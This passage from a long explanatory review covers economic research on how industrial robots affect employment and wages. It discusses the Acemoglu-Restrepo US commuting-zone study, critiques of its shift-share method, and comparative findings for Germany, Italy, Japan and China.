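Finally, every robot counts as one, whatever its size, price or quality. The 2015 version of *Robots at Work* reports that list prices in six large economies fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, while prices adjusted for quality fell by about 80 percent. These figures imply that the average robot became about two and a half times as good in 15 years. "One more robot per thousand workers" therefore meant a larger change in 2005 than in 1990, which makes it risky to apply an estimate from one period to another. Price data do not solve this problem. They are a poor guide to how much a firm saved, because the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of an installed system.

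### Workers and spending that leave the industry

An industry comparison works well for questions about the industry itself, such as whether it became more productive, lowered its prices, or changed its mix of workers. When a firm that adopts robots takes business from a domestic rival, the gain and loss cancel out in the industry total. That total still includes orders taken from foreign rivals, so some of the growth in robot-using industries may have come at the expense of the same industries abroad.

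Output per worker can rise without any gain in efficiency, however. If 100 workers produce $10 million of value added and robots replace 20 of them without changing output, value added per worker rises from $100,000 to $125,000, even if the robots cost as much as the wages they save. Restrepo warns for this reason that higher sales per worker only show that production relies more on machines or skills. Total factor productivity is a better test because it also counts the robots as an input, and robots' effect on it did remain in the comparison within manufacturing.

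This method is also suited to testing the task model's prediction that the labor share falls in industries that automate. Graetz and Michaels (2015) found no significant change in that share.

For employment, the method can mislead in both directions. Suppose a car industry with 1,000 workers cuts 100 jobs because of robots. If all 100 people move to a construction industry that also had 1,000 workers, car making shrinks by 10 percent and construction grows by 10 percent. The comparison shows a gap of 20 percentage points, although nobody is out of work. The gap is 10 points if they move to hospitals, which are not among the 14 industries, and it is also 10 points if none of them ever works again.

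Most services are missing from the data, so if cheaper cars leave households more money to spend in restaurants and shops, the estimates also miss the jobs this creates. The finding that robots did not significantly reduce total hours therefore means only that hours in industries that added many robots did not clearly fall relative to hours in the other industries in the sample.

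## Exposed regions in the United States, and the dispute over the method

Comparing regions can capture what happens to workers and spending that leave an industry but stay in the area. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones and compared changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. They stopped at 2007 to exclude the Great Recession. Zones whose industries adopted more robots lost jobs and pay relative to the rest. The main doubts are whether robots caused this difference and what it implies for the country as a whole.

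### Calculating a town's exposure

There are no statistics on the number of robots in each commuting zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted robot growth from each zone's mix of industries. They first measured how fast robots spread in each of 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. Suppose carmakers employed 100,000 people in 1990 and went from 500 robots in 1993 to 1,700 in 2007, an increase of 12 per thousand workers. If their output rose by 40 percent over the same period, they would have needed 40 percent more robots, or 2 more per thousand workers, even without changing their methods. Acemoglu and Restrepo subtract these 2, which come from growth rather than from machines taking over more tasks, leaving an adjusted robot growth of 10 per thousand workers. The subtraction makes little difference for most industries, which had few robots in 1993.

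They then weighted each industry's figure by that industry's share of local employment and added up the results. The table shows this calculation for an invented town.

| Industry | Adjusted robot growth per thousand workers | Share of the town's employment | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 10 | 11% | 1.1 |
| Metal products | 6 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Food and beverages | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |
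| Everything else | 0 | 79% | 0 |
| Whole town | | 100% | 1.5 |

The town's exposure is 1.5 robots per thousand workers. In a second town, car making employs 1 percent of workers instead of 11 percent, and the other 10 percent work in services instead. Its exposure is 0.5. The gap between the two towns, one robot per thousand workers, is about as large as the real gap between Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile of exposure, and Omaha, at the 25th. The gap between Detroit and West Palm Beach, near the two ends of the ranking, is about nine.

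Economists call this a shift-share design because it combines industry-wide changes (the shifts) with local industry shares. Acemoglu and Restrepo used shares from 1970, long before most robots arrived, so that robots could not have influenced those shares.

For the industry-wide changes, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the average robot growth in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. American robot purchases can have domestic causes that also affect jobs directly. For example, a strong union might push up wages at US carmakers, which would then buy more robots and also hire fewer people for reasons unrelated to the robots. If an industry adds robots in Europe as well, better technology is the more likely cause. The five countries were somewhat ahead of the United States in robotics, while Germany was so far ahead that they left it out. European figures also helped because the IFR has broken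 down American robots by industry only since 2004.

One indirect check suggests that the prediction works. Zones with higher exposure had more robot integrators, the companies that install, program and maintain robots.

### The difference between exposed zones and others

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared zones in the same part of the country and adjusted for differences in population, education, age, race, the importance of manufacturing, Chinese imports and the share of routine jobs. For each additional robot per thousand workers in the European measure, the share of the population with a private-sector job fell by 0.45 percentage points and hourly wages fell by 0.88 percent, relative to other zones. They followed average wages within 250 groups of people of the same sex, age, education and race so that layoffs of low-paid workers would not distort the wage figure.

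These figures still refer to European robots. American exposure was higher by 1.15 robots for each additional robot in the European measure, so Acemoglu and Restrepo in effect divided both figures by 1.15. Their two main local results are that one more American robot per thousand workers lowers a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other zones. The conversion is rough because they had to extrapolate American robot growth by industry from 2004–2007 to a 14-year period. Another way of estimating the missing years gave almost the same employment result, 0.40 points.

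One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, so a fall of 0.39 percentage points in the employment ratio means 6.5 jobs lost per robot, which Acemoglu and Restrepo describe as about six. With 120,000 more robots in the country, that is roughly 750,000 jobs. By a similar calculation, competition from Chinese imports reduced the employment ratio by about 1 percentage point, two and a half times the fall from robots.

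### Who lost jobs and pay

Factory jobs made up only about a third of the loss, or 0.16 of the 0.45 points. Most of the other jobs disappeared in construction, retail and personal services, which fits the idea that a town spends less when it earns less in factory wages. By this breakdown, the roughly six jobs an area lost per robot were a little over two factory jobs and about four others.

In manufacturing, the losses occurred in the industries that use the most robots, and other manufacturing industries showed no significant change. Machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials lost the most work. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no occupation that clearly gained. In the task model, lower costs should increase demand for the tasks that people still do, but any such increase occurred outside the regions most exposed to robots.

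The employment ratio fell by 0.57 points for men, who mainly lost factory jobs, and by 0.34 points for women, who mainly lost jobs elsewhere. People at nearly every level of education lost, and even those with a master's or doctoral degree did not gain. Wages fell mostly in the bottom third of the distribution, but among people without a college degree the losses extended up to the 85th percentile.

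About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, and more people drew retirement and disability benefits. There is some sign that people moved away, but the estimates are imprecise, and these moves account for only about a quarter of the fall in the number of jobs. House prices and rents also fell. Income from sources other than wages did not change significantly, perhaps because the owners of the factories and robots live elsewhere.

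### Earlier decline, Chinese imports and other machines

Towns that make cars and metal parts might have been losing jobs even without robots. To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether the zones that later had high robot exposure were already falling behind between 1970 and 1990. In their main version, which gives populous zones more weight, they found a difference in employment trends of 0.006 points, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.07. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as clearly different from zero. They found no sign of an earlier decline in wages either.

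The check is less convincing when every zone is weighted equally. The estimate is then −0.22 with a standard error of 0.15, too imprecise to rule out an earlier decline almost half as large as the later effect. But adjusting for each zone's earlier employment trend did not shrink the later effect. It also stayed at about 0.5 points when Acemoglu and Restrepo compared each zone's change in the 1990s with its own change after 2000, which removes any steady decline.

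Chinese competition hit many factory towns in the same years. But the manufacturing industries that faced the largest rise in Chinese imports tended to add fewer robots. Adjusting for those imports barely changed the result, and adjusting for trade with Mexico, offshoring, and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea also made little difference.

The treatment of textiles, paper and printing matters more. These industries shrank for reasons unrelated to robots and bought few of them, so towns that depended on them lost jobs despite having little exposure to robots. Those losses make robots look less harmful by comparison. Without an adjustment for these industries, the estimated employment effect is about 30 percent smaller, though still clearly negative. Acemoglu and Restrepo have a good reason for making the adjustment, but the size of the estimate depends partly on such choices.

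They also tested whether other investment had the same effect. Zones whose industries invested heavily in computers or in capital generally did no worse than others, and if anything slightly better. This fits the task model, in which a better version of an existing machine takes no task away from a worker. But the test does not separate robots from other automation that factories buy along with them. In a footnote to the 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that a plant may install digital monitoring systems together with its robots. The estimate would then measure their combined effect, and "jobs lost per robot" would overstate the effect of a robot alone.

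### What has to be random

Shift-share designs are common well beyond research on robots. According to *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024), they account for about one in eight of the instruments used in recent National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working papers. Economists used them for decades without agreeing on which assumptions make the results valid, and they now recognize two possible justifications.

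One approach relies on the local industry shares. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018), in *Bartik Instruments*, showed that a shift-share estimate is mathematically the same as one that uses the shares themselves as instruments, and that the industry-wide changes only determine how much weight each share gets. For robots, this means assuming that if robots had not spread, employment would have followed the same trend in places with many car workers and places with few, even if it started at different levels.

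*Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) explains the other justification, which requires the industry-wide changes, rather than the shares, to be as good as random. Suppose a lottery decided which industries got better robots. Factory towns might be in trouble for many reasons, but among factory towns, only luck would determine which ones had the winning industries. The lottery needs many industries, though, and none of them can be too important. If there were only three and a declining one won, researchers would mistake its decline for an effect of robots.

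The first justification is hard to defend for robots. In their 2024 guide, Borusyak and colleagues give *Robots and Jobs* as an example of a study with "generic" industry shares. A high share of car workers exposes a town to robots, but also to fuel prices, foreign competition, new management methods and anything else that affects carmakers. A well-known study of Chinese imports uses essentially the same shares to measure exposure to those imports. Unless they adjust for other shocks, the two studies can't both be right that only their own shock matters.

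That leaves the second justification, and Acemoglu and Restrepo do argue mainly from differences in technological advances between industries. But they have only 19 industries, and robots are rare in most of them. To judge whether there are enough industries, Borusyak and colleagues recommend calculating an "effective number" of shocks, which falls when a few industries dominate. If one industry has half the weight and ten others share the rest equally, the effective number is less than four.

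Using European robot data solves only part of this problem. It filters out causes specific to the United States, such as a dispute between American carmakers and their unions. But a change that affects the same industry on both continents, such as a new way of organizing production, could still lead firms both to buy robots and to cut jobs.

### Dependence on the car industry

Differences in the share of car workers explain 67 percent of the variation in robot exposure between zones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues developed a way to calculate each industry's contribution to a shift-share estimate, called its Rotemberg weight. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry's weight is between 50 and 90 percent, depending on the version. The national estimate therefore comes largely from comparing car-making regions with other regions over 17 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that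 the estimate may be sensitive to anything else that happened to car-making regions in that period.

In response, they split exposure into the part from car making and the part from all other industries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment ratio by 0.46 points if it came from car making and by 0.37 points if it came from elsewhere. The difference is well within the margin of error. The estimate for other industries is about three times its standard error, so the employment effect does not depend on cars alone.

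The evidence on wages outside the car industry is weaker. Over the full period, the estimated fall is 0.72 percent, about twice its standard error. When Acemoglu and Restrepo treated the 1990s and the years after 2000 as separate periods, the estimated fall was larger but so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero.

They also removed the ten most exposed zones, including Detroit and Lansing, and the employment effect grew from 0.45 to 0.57 points, so Detroit's troubles do not drive the result. Carmakers' value added grew between 1992 and 2007, so the industry as a whole was not shrinking either. But an industry can grow while its older plants close and new ones open elsewhere. In a regional study that uses industry shares from 1970, such a move could look like an effect of robots.

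Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues advise economists to check earlier trends for the industries with the most weight. When they did this for the study of Chinese imports, they found that places with many workers in those industries were already following different trends before the imports arrived. In the robot study, exposure follows the car industry so closely that the check for 1970 to 1990 is largely a check on car-making regions. Those regions passed the main version of the check, but it can't detect a problem that began after 1990.

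### Standard errors that may be too small

A study of 722 zones may have far fewer than 722 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a car town in Michigan and another in Ohio both lose jobs because drivers start buying a different kind of car. Both towns have high robot exposure because both make cars. An economist who treats them as independent cases will count their losses as two separate confirmations of the effect of robots, even though the same change in demand caused both.

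Acemoglu and Restrepo's usual standard errors allow for such links between zones in the same state but not across state lines, such as between Michigan and Ohio. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019) showed in simulations that this can make standard errors in shift-share studies much too small, so that chance patterns look like real effects. They derived a new formula to correct the problem. Borusyak and colleagues provided a second correction by showing that one can get the same estimate from a regression in which each observation is an industry instead of a region. In that regression, the robot study would have only 19 observations.

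Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the correction by Borusyak and colleagues and found no systematic difference from their original standard errors. They suggest that their adjustments for Chinese imports and the decline of manufacturing had already removed the most important shocks that car towns or textile towns share. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the corrections are reliable only with many industries of similar importance, and here one industry dominates. The true uncertainty around the employment effect of 0.39 points could therefore be larger than its standard error of 0.09.

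### From regions to the nation

The regional estimates don't capture the missing intercept, which here includes cheaper goods for buyers in other regions and higher profits for shareholders who live there. To estimate it, Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model in which commuting zones trade goods with each other and share the income from capital. They assumed that a robot does the work of three people and reduces the cost of the tasks it takes over by 30 percent. (Restrepo's later calculation for European firms implied a saving of 70 percent.) They could not observe how many people stop working when wages fall or how scarce the services of robot integrators are, so they chose values for both that made the model reproduce their local estimates. They could then calculate what happens when robots spread across the whole country.

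In this calculation, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That is a loss of about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. The gain shared by all zones is therefore about 0.19 points of employment, or half the local loss of 0.39 points. If the shared gain were also 0.39 points, robots would have had no effect on national employment, but the differences between commuting zones would be the same.

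Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the national figures change little under other reasonable assumptions about costs and trade. The figures change more when the model itself changes, as it did between the two versions of their study.

| Version | Local effect on employment and wages | Local jobs lost per robot | National effect on employment and wages | National jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
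| 2017 working paper | −0.37 points, −0.73% | 6.2 | −0.34 points, −0.5% | 5.6 |
| 2017, counting only losses in the most exposed industries | – | – | −0.18 points, −0.25% | 3 |
| 2020 article | −0.39 points, −0.77% | about 6 | −0.20 points, −0.42% | 3.3 |

The local estimates are almost the same in both versions, but the main national estimate fell from 5.6 jobs lost per robot to 3.3. Nearly all of the drop comes from a change in how Acemoglu and Restrepo modeled the links between regions. Their lower figure from 2017 is close to the final one for a different reason, which is that they counted only jobs lost in the industries with the most robots and assumed that other losses had other causes.

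News reports and commentaries still quote several of these numbers, often without saying which effect they measure. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a short summary of the working paper, probably helped popularize the figure of 5.6. It presents 5.6 as the number of jobs lost in the local labor market for each robot added there, but the working paper gives 5.6 as the national figure and 6.2 as the local one.

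The model also holds all technology except robots fixed, so it can't include new tasks that firms might create as labor becomes cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution with the national estimates than with the local ones.

### The evidence after 2007

The published article also follows the commuting zones to 2014. The table gives the local effects of one more robot per thousand workers, calculated the same way for each period.

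| Period | Employment-to-population ratio (percentage points) | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 | −0.77% |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 | −1.13% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 | −1.19% |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 | −1.60% |

Extending the comparison to 2014 makes the employment effect about 40 percent smaller and the wage effect considerably larger, whether the comparison starts in 1990 or 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in the affected areas kept falling relative to other places, and that employers then restored some of the jobs. The local estimates imply a loss of about 756,000 jobs from 120,000 additional robots by 2007, and a slightly smaller loss of 720,000 jobs from 180,000 additional robots by 2014. The later figures are harder to interpret because the recession hit some regions much harder than others for reasons unrelated to robots.

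The Century Foundation, an American think tank, studied the recovery from 2009 to 2017, when the number of robots rose from 0.75 to 1.81 per thousand workers. It compared 262 metropolitan areas, using survey data from 2004 to 2017 on people with no more than a high school diploma. One more robot per thousand workers raised the employment rate of men under 25 in this group by 1.2 percentage points and that of women aged 25 to 64 by 1 point. It had no clear effect on younger women or older men. Nationally, wages did not fall significantly for any of these groups, and young women's wages rose by about 2 percent.

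The losses appeared among young factory workers in Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, the region with by far the most robots. For each additional robot per thousand workers, their employment rate fell by 3.5 percentage points and their wages by about 4 percent. Older factory workers in the region kept their jobs and pay. Among all young people without a college education in these states, including those outside manufacturing, robots had almost no effect on employment.

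The think tank also calculated that robots alone would have reduced the employment rate of young, less-educated people in these states from 34 percent in 2009 to about 30 percent in 2017. The rate actually rose to 45.5 percent, and the think tank concludes that the economic recovery masked the harm from robots. The 30 percent figure appears to come from applying the estimate for factory workers to everyone. The estimate for all young people in the region would imply a fall of only about 0.3 percentage points.

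The Century Foundation's results do not directly contradict those of Acemoglu and Restrepo, because the two studies cover different people and periods. The method may also explain part of the difference. The foundation adjusted for each area's unemployment rate, which hides some of the robots' effect if they raise that rate by putting people out of work. Factories also tend to hire people and buy machines at the same time during a recovery, which can make robots seem to create jobs. Another weakness of the estimates for young factory workers is that an employment rate for manufacturing is hard to define, because people without a job belong to an industry only through their last one.

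Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, offer another possible reason for a weaker effect in later years. They reanalyzed American commuting zones from 1990 to 2007 and found that robots reduced employment at first but increased it once an industry had enough of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results are weakly consistent with this, since the loss per robot was larger when they left out the ten most exposed zones. However, the difference is small compared with the margin of error, and both estimates show losses. Restrepo argues that later robots often replace older machines instead of workers, which would also weaken the effect over time but not necessarily make it positive.

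For American workers as a whole, the effect also depends on how many robots firms buy. Acemoglu and Restrepo considered a scenario from the Boston Consulting Group in which the United States would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers between 2015 and 2025. By their estimates, this would have lowered the national employment ratio by 1 percentage point and wage growth by 2 percentage points over the decade. Even at the 2025 pace of installation, American firms would add less than half as many robots in ten years. By the same estimates, the employment ratio would then fall by at most half a percentage point, and by less if the effect of each robot has weakened since 2007.

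## Exposed regions in Germany and other countries

In 1994, Germany had almost two industrial robots per thousand workers, about four times as many as the United States. It also kept far more of its factory jobs, which still made up about 25 percent of employment in 2014, compared with less than 9 percent in the United States. Dauth and colleagues applied the American method to 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. Counties with more exposure to robots lost factory jobs, but their total employment did not fall relative to other counties. If robots had had the same effect as in American commuting zones, German car towns would have lost many jobs overall.

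### Factory jobs lost and service jobs gained

The German study uses social security records, which cover almost all private-sector employees and show each person's plant, occupation and pay. Dauth and colleagues predicted each county's robot growth from its mix of 25 industries. The car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers over these 20 years, while the average county added 4.6. The most exposed counties were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi build cars. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they used robot growth abroad, here in seven other European countries. They also adjusted for each county's workforce and broad industry mix, for trade with China and Eastern Europe, and for investment in computers and communications equipment.

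One more robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing employment in a German county by 0.47 percent and raised other employment there by 0.72 percent. That amounts to 1.7 fewer factory jobs and 2 more jobs in other sectors per robot. American areas lost only slightly more factory jobs per robot, so most of the difference between the two countries is in employment outside manufacturing.

The estimate for total employment is a gain of 0.3 jobs per robot, with a margin of error from a loss of about four jobs to a gain of almost five. The correction by Adão, Kolesár and Morales for regions with similar industries narrows that range to between a loss of two and a gain of two and a half. Both ranges exclude the American loss of about six. The shift from factory to service jobs is less certain. With the same correction, the factory loss and the gain elsewhere are each about 1.6 times their standard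 errors, so either could be due to chance.

Almost 90 percent of the gain was in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, that firms sell to other firms. Restaurants, hotels and hairdressers hardly grew. Dauth and colleagues think that plants with robots produced more and bought more local services, but outsourcing could create the same pattern. If a car plant moves 50 cleaners to a contractor, the statistics show 50 fewer factory jobs and 50 more service jobs, even though no robot has replaced a cleaner. The economists acknowledge that automation may have accelerated outsourcing, but they do not estimate how much of the gain outsourcing explains.

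The evidence that services make up for lost factory jobs also comes mostly from places that build cars. Dauth and colleagues estimated the effects of car-industry robots and all other robots separately, and found that both reduced factory employment by a similar amount. But one more car-industry robot per thousand workers raised employment outside manufacturing by 0.71 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for one more robot from any other industry. The estimate for other robots is too imprecise to rule out a sizable gain.

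Some of the growth in services may also have started before the robots arrived. In West Germany, the counties that later had high exposure were already adding service jobs somewhat faster between 1984 and 1994. Adjusting for earlier growth reduces the estimated gain there from 0.68 to 0.54 percent.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The records also show where the people working in each county in 2014 had been in 1994. The table uses these origins to break down the effect of one more robot per thousand workers. Each figure is a percentage of the sector's employment in 1994.

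| Situation in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Already at the same plant | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| At another plant in the same sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labor market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In the same region but the other sector | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| In another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Out of work | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

Robots made factory workers more likely to stay at their plant and less likely to find a job at another one. Together, these effects caused a small net loss of manufacturing jobs among people who already worked in the sector. More than half of the total loss came from young people who would otherwise have started their careers in a factory. Most of the additional service jobs also went to new entrants and none went to former factory workers, so the shift from manufacturing to services happened between generations.

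Plants kept workers partly by giving them different work. Three-quarters of the additional employment at the original plant was in a new occupation. On average, these occupations paid more, involved less routine work and employed more graduates. Young people also changed their education. For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of university graduates among workers under 30 rose by 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. Dauth and colleagues suggest that young people entering the labour market may even have gained in the long run, but they do not track their earnings.

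The study followed about 720,000 people aged 22 to 44 who worked in manufacturing in 1994. Over the next 20 years, workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot growth spent 171 more days at their original plant than workers in an industry at the 25th percentile. They spent only about 30 more days employed overall, a difference that could be due to chance. They also earned roughly €3,400 less in total over the two decades, or about 9 percent of one year's pay, which is well within the margin of error too.

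Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed at their plant benefited and those who had to leave lost. Earnings from the original plant rose by about 43 percent of a year's pay. But the 171 extra days of employment there would bring in about as much at ordinary pay, so the increase reflects longer employment rather than higher pay per day.

The effect on earnings also differed by occupation. Machine operators in industries with high robot growth lost about 41 percent of a year's pay over the 20 years, compared with operators in industries with low growth. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists appear to have gained slightly, but the estimates are not clearly different from zero.

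### What changed between the 2017 and 2021 versions

Many accounts of the German research still rely on the 2017 working paper, which differs from the 2021 article in several ways. In 2017, Dauth and colleagues estimated a loss of 2.1 factory jobs per robot, or about 275,000 jobs in total, which would be 23 percent of the decline in German manufacturing employment since 1994. With the later figure of 1.7, the same calculation gives about 220,000 jobs.

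The working paper also reported that factory workers kept their jobs but earned lower wages. Dauth and colleagues suggested that unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a plant, had accepted lower pay in return for keeping jobs. The 2021 article no longer finds a clear effect on average earnings, although its estimated loss is larger. For a worker with high rather than low exposure, the estimate rose from about €1,300 over 20 years to about €3,400. The standard error of that estimate roughly quadrupled after the economists switched to a more consistent industry classification and to standard errors that allow for shocks common to a whole industry. The effect on earnings is therefore uncertain, and the later result does not show that robots left earnings unchanged.

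In their working paper, Dauth and colleagues concluded that robots had helped to lower the labor share, a finding missing from the 2021 article. They estimated that, from 2004 to 2014, one more robot per thousand workers raised a county's output per worker by 0.54 percent without raising average wages. The part of output per worker that did not go to employees grew by about 2 percent. These estimates are their only direct evidence on the labor share, and they cover a single decade.

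The working paper also compared the two decades and found that robots caused no notable job losses from 1994 to 2004 but significantly reduced total employment from 2004 to 2014. The 2021 article omits this comparison but reports results for 1994 to 2007, when the estimated loss of factory jobs was only 0.13 percent and could have been zero. The finding that robots did not reduce total employment in Germany therefore averages over a favorable period and a less favorable one.

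### Italy, Japan, China and a group of EU countries

Italy has had the second-largest stock of robots in Europe since the early 1990s. Dottori (2020), in *Robots and employment*, used much the same method to compare 784 Italian local labor markets between 1991 and 2016. Robots had no clear effect on total employment. Manufacturing employment fell somewhat in exposed areas, but this result became weak or insignificant once the study adjusted for trade and computer investment. Employment outside manufacturing did not clearly change, so there was no clear gain in services like the one in Germany.

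The results for individual Italian workers are closer to the German results. Factory workers more exposed to robots stayed longer with their original firm and earned slightly higher wages there. New workers were less likely to enter industries with many robots. Dottori estimates that robots explain about a fifth of the fall in manufacturing's share of new workers.

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) studies Japan using a different method, based on robot prices. Since 1978, the Japan Robot Association has recorded the number and sales value of robots shipped, by industry and by use, such as welding or assembly. Prices fell more for welding robots than for assembly robots, so they fell more for makers of transport equipment, which do a lot of welding, than for electronics makers, which mostly need assembly robots. When an industry's robot prices fell by 1 percent, it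 used 1.54 percent more robots and employed 0.44 percent more people.

Adachi and colleagues then used these price changes to predict robot growth in Japanese commuting zones. One more robot per thousand workers raised factory employment by 5.9 percent and total employment by 1.9 percent, with no clear change outside manufacturing. But population also grew by 1.8 percent, so the employment-to-population ratio hardly changed. If the new residents came from other parts of Japan, much of the local gain may have been offset by losses elsewhere. Average working hours fell by 1.9 percent, so total hours worked stayed about the same. Hourly wages rose by 4 percent.

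A booming car industry could affect robot prices through its own orders, but Adachi and colleagues got similar industry-level results using either export prices or the prices that other industries paid. The results also held without the car and electrical industries. However, the price differences still come from only 13 industries.

In China, exposed workers did much worse. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2025), in *How do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, used repeated surveys of the same households. They found that an increase in robot exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference in exposure, lowered employment by 7 percent and hourly earnings by 8 percent. People who kept their jobs worked 8 percent more hours, which made up for most of the drop in hourly pay. The effects were concentrated among less-educated people and were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers,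 whereas in Germany mainly young entrants lost factory jobs.

Labor force participation in China fell by only 1 percent, which suggests that most people who lost work kept looking for it. In the United States, about three-quarters of people who lost work stopped looking. *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the study, also found that exposed workers took more technical training and retired earlier. Household consumption did not fall, because families borrowed 10 percent more.

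A 2018 study by Chiacchio and colleagues covers regions in six EU countries, including Italy, up to 2007. According to Dottori, it found that robots lowered the employment rate, though by less than in the United States, and had no significant effect on wages.

The table compares the regional results. Effects are for one more robot per thousand workers, except in China.

| Country | Period | Method | Employment | Wages |
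|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1990–2007 | Industry mix and European robot growth | −0.39 points | −0.77% |
| Germany | 1994–2014 | Industry mix and robot growth in seven other countries | +0.01 points, not significant | −0.04%, not significant |
| Italy | 1991–2016 | Industry mix and robot growth in other European countries | No significant effect | No significant effect on average wages of existing factory workers |
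| Japan | 1978–2017 | Industry mix and robot prices | +0.12 points, not significant (number of workers +1.9%) | +4.0% per hour |
| China | 2010s | Repeated household survey | −7% per standard deviation | −8% per hour |
| Six EU countries | Up to 2007 | Comparison of regions | Negative, smaller than in the United States | No significant effect |

"Points" are percentage points of the employment-to-population ratio. The German ratio leaves out civil servants and the self-employed, but including them does not change the result.

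In studies that measured both output and employment, robots generally reduced the factory labor used per unit of output. In Japan, a 1 percent fall in robot prices raised an industry's output by 0.62 percent and its employment by 0.44 percent, although the difference between these figures is within the margin of error. Japanese factories sold enough additional goods to hire more people. In Germany's exposed counties, output per worker rose and factory employment fell, but other local employers hired more people. In the United States, both factories and other local employers cut jobs.

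### Possible reasons for the differences

Germany and Japan make many of the world's robots, so robot production might have created jobs there that the United States missed. Five of the 20 largest robot makers were originally German, and only one was American. Dauth and colleagues tested this in their working paper by checking whether employment grew faster in the nine German districts with major robot makers. It grew about 4 percent less than in comparable districts, a difference within the margin of error. The test is crude because the economists did not know how many people the robot makers' plants employed.

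RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, says domestic robot production is one of the things that set Japan's experience apart. But when Adachi and colleagues removed robot makers' employees from their industry figures, the results barely changed. Neither test supports domestic production as the explanation. The effect of companies that install robots is harder to assess because the German study does not count them separately. In the United States, exposed areas had more of these companies and still lost jobs.

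Export demand could plausibly explain the German result, because a carmaker that sells worldwide can expand more when its costs fall. Nearly all the growth in services came from car-industry robots, which fits this explanation. Dauth and colleagues mention it but do not test whether robots increased exports. They adjust for trade with China and Eastern Europe, which hardly changes the loss of factory jobs, but this does not test the explanation either. Adachi and colleagues tested it directly for Japan and found that cheaper robots raised domestic sales but not exports, so exports do not seem to explain why Japanese factories hired more people.

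The evidence on unions is more direct. Dauth and colleagues divided German counties by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993. In counties with strong unions, robots increased employment at workers' original plants twice as much as in the others. Factory employment in the strongly unionized counties fell by 0.26 percent per additional robot per thousand workers, compared with 0.75 percent where unions were weaker. The difference between the two losses is within the margin of error, and the two groups of counties may differ in other ways. Unions and works councils could explain why German plants kept their workers, but not why cleaning and IT companies hired more people.

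Adachi and colleagues similarly argue that long-term employment, pay that rises with seniority, and company-based unions in Japan made workers less likely to resist robots and so helped firms adopt them early. Chiacchio and colleagues attribute the smaller job losses in Europe to stronger employment protection. Neither explanation comes from a direct comparison of countries with different labor laws.

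Robots could do less harm where the workforce is older, because a plant whose workers are retiring can install robots without laying anyone off. None of these regional studies tests whether they do. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that aging encourages automation, and in Germany robots moved young people from factories into services. In China, prime-age and older workers had larger losses, which suggests that robots did more than replace retiring workers.

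Another possibility is that robots do less harm in countries that already have many of them, because firms increasingly replace old robots rather than workers. Japan fits this idea, since Adachi and colleagues found suggestive evidence that employment gains came mainly in the later years. Germany fits in that it started with many robots, but contrary to this idea, their effect on employment was worse in the second decade than in the first. In the United States, too, the estimated loss per robot was larger for 2000 to 2007 than for the whole period from 1990.

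Differences in method explain part of the disagreement, but probably not the basic contrast between Germany and the United States, since Dauth and colleagues largely copied the American approach. Unlike Acemoglu and Restrepo, however, they did not subtract the robots that an industry would have bought simply because it grew. A growing carmaker buys more robots and also hires more people, so the German measure may make robots look better for employment. Using robot growth abroad does not solve this problem if car making is booming across Europe. This omission could also matter more in Germany than in the United States, because German industries started with many more robots.

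The Japanese results depend more clearly on method. When Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) used IFR's robot counts and followed the American approach, they found no clear relationship between robots and total employment. They still found a positive relationship in manufacturing, so the finding of growth in Japanese factory jobs does not come only from using robot prices.

The choice of outcome also makes Japan and the United States look further apart than they are. One more robot per thousand workers raised the number of people in work by 1.9 percent in Japanese areas and lowered it by 1.7 percent in American ones, a gap of 3.6 percent. The gap in the employment-to-population ratio, which allows for people moving in and out, is about half a percentage point, or less than 1 percent of employment.

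## Firms that adopt robots: France and the dispute over job growth

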